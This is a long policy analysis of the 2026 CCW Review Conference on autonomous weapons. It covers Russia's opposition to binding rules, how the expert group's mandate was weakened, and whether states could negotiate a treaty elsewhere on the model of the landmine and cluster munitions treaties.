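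Russia says new limits on autonomous weapons are unnecessary, and it has resisted a common procedure even for legal reviews. If it wanted restraint but could not trust its rivals, it would probably ask for inspections instead, or offer limits on condition that the United States and Ukraine accepted them too. It may still fear one-sided restraint, but that fear alone does not explain its position.

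### The claim that supporters have nothing to lose

Postnikov's remark to Interfax about the supporters of an immediate ban is probably true, but it is less revealing than it sounds. Suppose 20 of the world's roughly 190 countries had serious autonomous weapons programmes. Even if having a programme had no effect on a country's opinion of a ban, about nine in ten supporters would have no programme, and neither would about nine in ten opponents, because that is the proportion among all countries.

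The positions of countries with programmes are better evidence, and they support his view. The United States, Russia, Israel and Turkey all have relevant weapons or large programmes and oppose binding rules. China is building prototypes and supports only a narrow ban on use. Ukraine, which is testing such weapons, has not committed itself.

France and Germany are major military powers with large arms industries, yet in 2025 they said they were ready to negotiate. They want only a narrow prohibition, so they could probably keep most of what they build. Pakistan, another military power that wants a treaty, may calculate that it would restrain its rival India more than Pakistan, so its support may also be self-interested.

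Mali and Niger voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, although neither is known for advanced weapons. Their ties with Moscow are a more likely explanation than any weapons programme of their own, and the votes are only indirect evidence of their views on binding rules.

Even a strong correlation between having autonomous weapons and opposing rules on them would not establish a motive. A government may oppose rules because it has the weapons, or it may have built the weapons because it already thought them lawful and useful. A dangerous neighbour can lead a country both to build drones and to distrust treaties. States with weapons programmes may also better understand what the weapons can do, as Postnikov implies, though other states may be freer to criticise the weapons.

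Changes over time are more informative. When the United States reversed its vote at the General Assembly in 2025, its government had changed much more than its weapons programmes. India moved the other way without giving up any weapons. Russia has remained opposed to binding rules even though it now appears to be testing autonomous weapons on a Ukrainian city. It held that position years before anyone had seen the V2U, so the V2U cannot have caused it. Russia may, however, have been protecting weapons it hoped to build, as Rogozin's remark about lethal robots suggests.

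The critics' explanation also fits poorly with the weapons Russia uses most. A two-tier treaty would barely restrict the standard Molniya and the Lancet, because a person picks their targets. It would restrict the V2U and the experimental Molniya, which matter far less to the Russian army today. If Russia wanted only to protect its present arsenal, it could negotiate for a treaty that spared nearly all of it. Its refusal even to start negotiations makes more sense if it wants to avoid limits on future weapons, or does not want other governments judging how it uses any of its weapons.

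## The November 2026 conference and the option of a treaty without Russia

At the start of the Seventh Review Conference, Russia refused to accept an agenda unless it limited when the European Union and other observers could speak.

### The dispute over observers

The EU is not a party to the Convention, although all 27 of its members are. It has attended as an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November, at the annual meetings on two of the existing protocols, Russia would consent to the agenda and the rules of procedure only if observers were restricted. Under its conditions, observer organisations would speak in a single slot at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner", and the whole slot would end if any party complained of a breach (Løvold, 2026, *Russian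 bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

A Russian delegate said the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer". The complaint has some basis, since the EU's members can all speak for themselves. But the meetings were about mines and unexploded munitions, which delegates could hardly discuss without mentioning the war in Ukraine. The conditions would also have let Russia silence every observer, including campaign groups, by objecting to one speech. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States, Britain and Panama also criticised the conditions. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

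Russia then blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda. The final document, which the UN disarmament office has published, also records that they did not adopt rules of procedure and could not agree on the opening part of a final declaration, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Nor did they formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working, which is largely what a Review Conference is for.

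The final document does not name the states that objected, but journalists' reports and Russia's own statements the week before are strong evidence that Russia was responsible. In 2022, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2* had already accused Russia of using the consensus rule the previous year to prevent action on incendiary weapons and anti-vehicle mines, and to keep the expert group from getting a more ambitious mandate.

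Delegates discussed autonomous weapons that week anyway, though much of the drafting took place in private. Several countries outside the Convention could not take part in the negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair in protest.

### The rival proposals

Before the conference, governments proposed three main plans for the expert group. The table compares them with the final decision, using figures from 日本時事新聞.

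| Plan | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal circulated as a conference document | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
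| Final decision | An instrument, legal form undecided | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

The seven countries argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating, instead of repeating the same discussion. The United States had already argued, in a working paper of 4 November, that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that armies could reduce the danger to civilians by using autonomy properly. It preferred a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

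The argument about ratification would be more persuasive with a shorter timetable. The laser protocol entered into force less than three years after its adoption. If the parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2027 and ratified it at the same speed, it would bind its first members in the second half of 2030. The Review Conference would consider the American text in 2031.

The number of states that supported each plan is harder to establish. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. They included Brazil, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Mexico, but not Britain. Løvold writes that a clear majority at the conference backed a protocol by 2028, but only about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

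*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swissinfo report that "nearly 100" countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, while the Guardian puts the number at "more than 100". On either count, if all of them were parties to the Convention, they made up more than three-quarters of its 128 members.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that the Guardian counted Ukraine, China and Iran among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. This is surprising because Ukraine had previously avoided taking a position and China had proposed only a narrow ban on use. "Willingness" may mean only that these states would not have objected, but even that would separate them from Russia.

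The same report lists France and Germany, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that resisted a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that France and Germany signed the October call. They may have wanted negotiations without insisting on a binding result, or have accepted a weaker outcome once it was clear that Russia would block a stronger one.

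### How the wording changed

The most detailed account of the drafting comes from Magnus Løvold, who publishes through Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. He also publicly criticized the talks while they were under way, telling Reuters on Friday that the draft deal seemed designed to keep them "trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process". Some of what he reports is second-hand, because the decisive meetings were closed.

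In his account, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
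| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

On Thursday the competing phrases were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. The term "framework protocol", which appeared on Friday afternoon, confused delegates because the Convention is already a framework to which states attach protocols.

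The most important concession on Friday night was probably dropping the "presumption" that the result would be a binding protocol unless states decided otherwise. Without it, supporters would have to win the argument about legal form again at the end. By 2:00 they had agreed to leave the form open altogether, and in exchange they wanted a commitment to negotiate and an assurance that the text would contain prohibitions and restrictions.

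Russia reportedly refused both. Its objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" is striking because the Convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". The objection also fits Vorontsov's opening-day statement, which a mandate promising new restrictions would have contradicted.

Russia's objection to "negotiate" is harder to explain as a defence of its interests, since it could have accepted the word and still blocked the finished text. According to Løvold, the head of the delegation said Moscow had not authorised it to agree to negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected that Russia was citing strict instructions as a bargaining tactic to win concessions. The instructions may also have been real, and would have matched what Postnikov had told Interfax a month earlier.

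### Checking the account

Other evidence supports the beginning and end of Løvold's sequence better than the middle. On Friday, Reuters saw a draft that asked states to "progressively develop further rules", words that also appear in Løvold's version of that afternoon's text. The Reuters story, published by The Straits Times as *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), also reports that Russia repeatedly took the floor that day with objections and minor amendments. The Guardian quoted the final phrase, "to elaborate by consensus", and reported that the talks ended just before 5 a.m. 日本時事新聞 confirms that the word "negotiate" does not appear in the official decision. Løvold is the main source for the changes between Friday night and 3:30, and he qualifies his account of Russia's last objections with "reportedly".

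In his headline, Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for blocking legal rules. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering and not working in good faith, while American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. Løvold's own description of the last night fits the diplomats' account, since every late objection that he attributes to a particular country came from Russia.

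American delegates could be more helpful because each concession to Russia brought the mandate closer to the non-binding text that the United States had already said it wanted. Russia made the last objections, but the United States also opposed the binding mandate that most states wanted. Even if Russia had dropped its objections at 2:00, the legal force of the resulting text would still have been undecided.

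### The mandate

The parties told the expert group to draw up an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying or developing.

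The group must then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year in Geneva. The 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the group will report to the 2028 meeting. Ten days of sessions will cost an estimated $348,700, and the Convention's support staff will gain one full-time post.

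The parties also endorsed the elements in the expert group's September report. This gives the group a starting text, but it is incomplete. In a working paper for the conference, the Red Cross noted that states had mostly confirmed general principles and had not agreed on any specific prohibitions or restrictions. It wanted negotiators to add its two proposed bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

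### Progress or failure

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively (ABC News). Switzerland's foreign ministry called it a significant step forward and said states would begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons. The ministry was praising the work of its own ambassador, Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, but it described the task accurately.

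The new mandate goes further than the old one. From 2023 to 2026 the group worked on the contents of a possible agreement. It now has to write the agreement, in two years instead of three. It also has to address the agreement's legal form, which it could avoid under earlier mandates. Supporters of a treaty also kept the 2028 deadline from one of their proposals.

Campaigners saw it differently. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said states had put off the problem for two more years. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, called the result "an empty agreement". The Red Cross regretted that states had missed the opportunity to agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, but considered the overwhelming support for negotiations a strong signal.

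Tegmark's description is too harsh, because it is harder to avoid specifics in a complete text than in a list of elements. But the improvements depend on agreement within the group, which adopts its report by consensus. Russia or the United States can prevent it from recommending a protocol, and could also insist on a text that only restates existing law. The Trump administration will still be in office when the group reports in 2028, so the group can recommend binding rules only if that administration and the Russian government change their minds or at least decide not to object.

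Russia could change its position, as the Pentagon did on blinding lasers in 1995, but it showed no sign of doing so at the November conference.

### The landmine and cluster munitions treaties

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention, where the consensus rule does not apply. Governments dissatisfied with the Convention's results have twice written a treaty elsewhere.

In May 1996 the Convention's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada hosted a conference of governments that wanted to go further. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them with an invitation to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 and sign a ban. Austria wrote the first draft. States negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States took part and asked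 for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The others refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December without the United States.

The cluster munitions treaty began with a refusal much like the one in November 2026. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and many do not explode until somebody picks them up. In November 2006 the Convention's Third Review Conference could not agree to negotiate on them. Norway announced a separate process, and 46 states meeting in Oslo in February 2007 committed to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin.

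| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the first meeting | Canada, October 1996 | Norway, February 2007 |
| Time from that meeting to an agreed text | 11 months | 15 months |
| Entry into force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Main military powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan |
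| Withdrawals in 2025–2026 | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

These dates support Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty and told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. She dismissed the American plan for a five-year process. Both treaties were quick partly because the governments most opposed to a ban could not block it. The negotiators also had a simpler task, since they banned whole classes of weapon and did not have to regulate the use of weapons that remained legal.

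The cluster munitions treaty needed an exception for certain weapons with fewer than ten heavy submunitions, if each one detects and engages a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself. Several European armies kept artillery shells of this kind. The submunitions descend over an area, scan it for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find, so they are arguably autonomous weapons. In 2008 governments saw the ability to pick out a target as a reason to keep a weapon, because it made indiscriminate harm less likely. Russia could cite that judgement to support its own argument about accuracy.

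### Effects on countries that stayed out

The landmine treaty had its clearest effects on its members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but it also affected countries outside it. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen have kept the option to do so. The open trade in them has almost disappeared. The United States never joined, but it restricted its own use of the mines for long periods and spent heavily on clearing them abroad.

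The treaty was only one cause of American restraint on anti-personnel mines. The United States last used them on a large scale in 1991 and stopped exporting them the following year, before the treaty existed. Campaigning and military doctrine also contributed, and it is difficult to separate their effects from the treaty's. The effect of a treaty is a little clearer with cluster munitions. Textron, the last American company to make cluster bombs, stopped in 2016 and partly blamed a political climate that made foreign sales difficult to approve. The cluster munitions treaty, which the United States had rejected, had helped to create that climate.

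The war in Ukraine shows the limits of this influence. Russia has used both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines extensively there, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Disapproval of the weapons had made it politically harder for Washington to supply them, but it still did so when an ally seemed to need them.

In the Convention's favor, Russia, the United States, China, India, Israel and Pakistan all joined its amended mines protocol, which is much weaker than the 1997 ban but legally binds them. They had also helped write it, so they could not dismiss it as the work of countries without serious armies. But Human Rights Watch and others have documented Russian mines and booby traps in Ukraine that appear to violate even these weaker rules.

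### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia and said the threat from it had grown. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine, a member of the landmine treaty, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty does not provide for suspension and does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

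Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can conclude from this that countries that give up a useful weapon when they feel safe may want it back when they no longer do. They can also conclude that a state that never joined a treaty, in this case Russia, can cause members to leave by threatening them.

But the withdrawals undermine the claim that such treaties bind only countries that would have acted the same way without them. Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and had long planned to defend it with mines. It joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them, which it probably would not have done otherwise. Its government would also have had no reason to leave if membership had made no difference. The treaty therefore restrained Finland for more than a decade. This does not show that Finland was wise to accept the restraint, and its government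 eventually decided that the disadvantages were too great.

More than 160 states remain in the landmine treaty. Most of them do not expect a powerful neighbour to invade, and the treaty's protection against mines in future civil wars and smaller conflicts may matter more to them than being able to use mines themselves.

### Where states could negotiate

Campaigners had been considering a treaty outside the Convention since the Sixth Review Conference failed in 2021. At the time, Amnesty International UK compared the situation to the one that had led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and ministers from Austria and New Zealand called for new law. Five years later, campaigners were still trying to get a mandate in Geneva.

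Governments that had spent years getting Russia and the United States to discuss a text did not want to abandon it just before the deadline. The UN and the Red Cross said in August 2026 that the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, PBS reported. In September, six governments sponsored a forum in New York with the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and others, where ministers again called for negotiations to begin at the conference.

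Shortly before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, said she would be "very surprised" if either country accepted legal restrictions there. She urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the two earlier treaties. On 21 November, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called on states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold reached the same conclusion. None of the three gave a start date for negotiations or named a government that had agreed to host them.

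Tegmark's word "assembly" probably refers to the UN General Assembly, which could start negotiations by majority vote. After three states prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia has not.

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could try something similar. If the expert group produces a good text in 2028 and one or two states block it, the Assembly could adopt it instead. The main military powers would have worked on the text for years, and Russia would lose its veto. This possibility gives supporters some leverage in the group, because Russia would have to consider that they could take the text to the Assembly if it objected. It also gives Russia a reason to keep the text weak from the beginning.

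At an independent conference, on the Canadian or Norwegian model, willing governments could limit the talks to states that already accepted the aim, and include a ban on targeting people, which the expert group left out. The Assembly would bring in nearly every country, and with them more opponents, but poorer states without a large mission in Geneva could take part more easily. A treaty negotiated there would also look less like the project of a few European and Latin American governments.

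Votes in the Assembly do not show that enough states would join either process. On 29 October its First Committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the Convention's parties to move towards negotiations, but many of those governments supported talks in the Convention because the military powers take part there. France and Germany would be the most important states to persuade. Few other likely members have large arms industries, so a treaty that included these two could affect exports as well as use.

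Negotiating a treaty elsewhere would not necessarily end the talks in Geneva. The Convention's parties kept discussing cluster munitions after the separate treaty was finished, and the United States promoted a weaker protocol that would have banned only older models. In 2011 about 50 states rejected it, largely because they feared it would make continued use of the weapons look acceptable. The same conflict could arise over autonomous weapons, with the expert group working on a weak text acceptable to Russia while other governments negotiate a stronger one that it rejects.

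### Whom a treaty without Russia would restrain

The strongest objection to leaving the Convention is that the countries with the most advanced weapons would stay out of a new treaty. 日本時事新聞 argues from Japan's point of view that a protocol binds only the states that join it, so Japan could end up with obligations while Russia, China and North Korea developed whatever weapons they liked. It therefore sees value in keeping the talks where the main powers take part.

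This is a good argument against a treaty with few members, but a weaker one for preferring the Convention. Russia could let a protocol pass and then decline to join it, which would leave Japan in the same position. If supporters moved the talks, they would lose Russia's participation in the drafting and perhaps a small chance that it would join, but they would not lose a Russian commitment, because Russia has not offered one.

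A treaty would have its greatest effect on countries that are neither leading producers of the weapons nor firmly opposed to them. Many governments will soon be able to buy drones that search for targets, as they already buy remotely piloted ones. A treaty could keep some of them from buying such drones to target people, or from using any of them in towns. If it prohibited members from helping anyone do what it bans, as the landmine treaty does, it could also restrict exports by companies in member countries. Export restrictions would matter most in civil wars and regional conflicts, where armies often depend on foreign suppliers.

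A treaty without Russia would do little about the drones Russia uses now. Their American chips arrive mainly through China, and neither the United States nor China would be likely to join. Ukraine and most of Russia's neighbours would probably stay out too, because of the same Russian threat that led five of those neighbours to leave the landmine treaty.

A treaty made by willing states might also influence the main powers indirectly, by making some uses of autonomous weapons disreputable. This worked best for mines and cluster munitions because anybody could see the harm; a photograph could show a child who had lost a leg beside a mine of a known type. An autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely piloted drone, and a government accused of using one can say that an operator chose the target. The treaty's supporters would need rules whose violation outsiders could recognise, such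 as a ban on using, in towns, drones that search for targets, or on sending out drones with no means of stopping them.

This favours a short treaty with a few clear prohibitions over a detailed one. The treaty would also come at an earlier stage than those on mines and cluster munitions, which followed decades of use, when many governments had decided that the weapons were not worth the harm. Governments have not yet settled that question for autonomous weapons, so a government would find it easier to join now but would have less evidence to persuade its generals.

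Governments do not have to choose a forum before the expert group meets on 1 March. A few of them could draft a text and find a host while the group works, which is roughly what Herlofson proposed. This would require few resources and let them start negotiations within months if the group made no progress in 2027. But supporters who still hope for American agreement may hesitate, because Washington could treat a parallel process as a reason to leave the talks.
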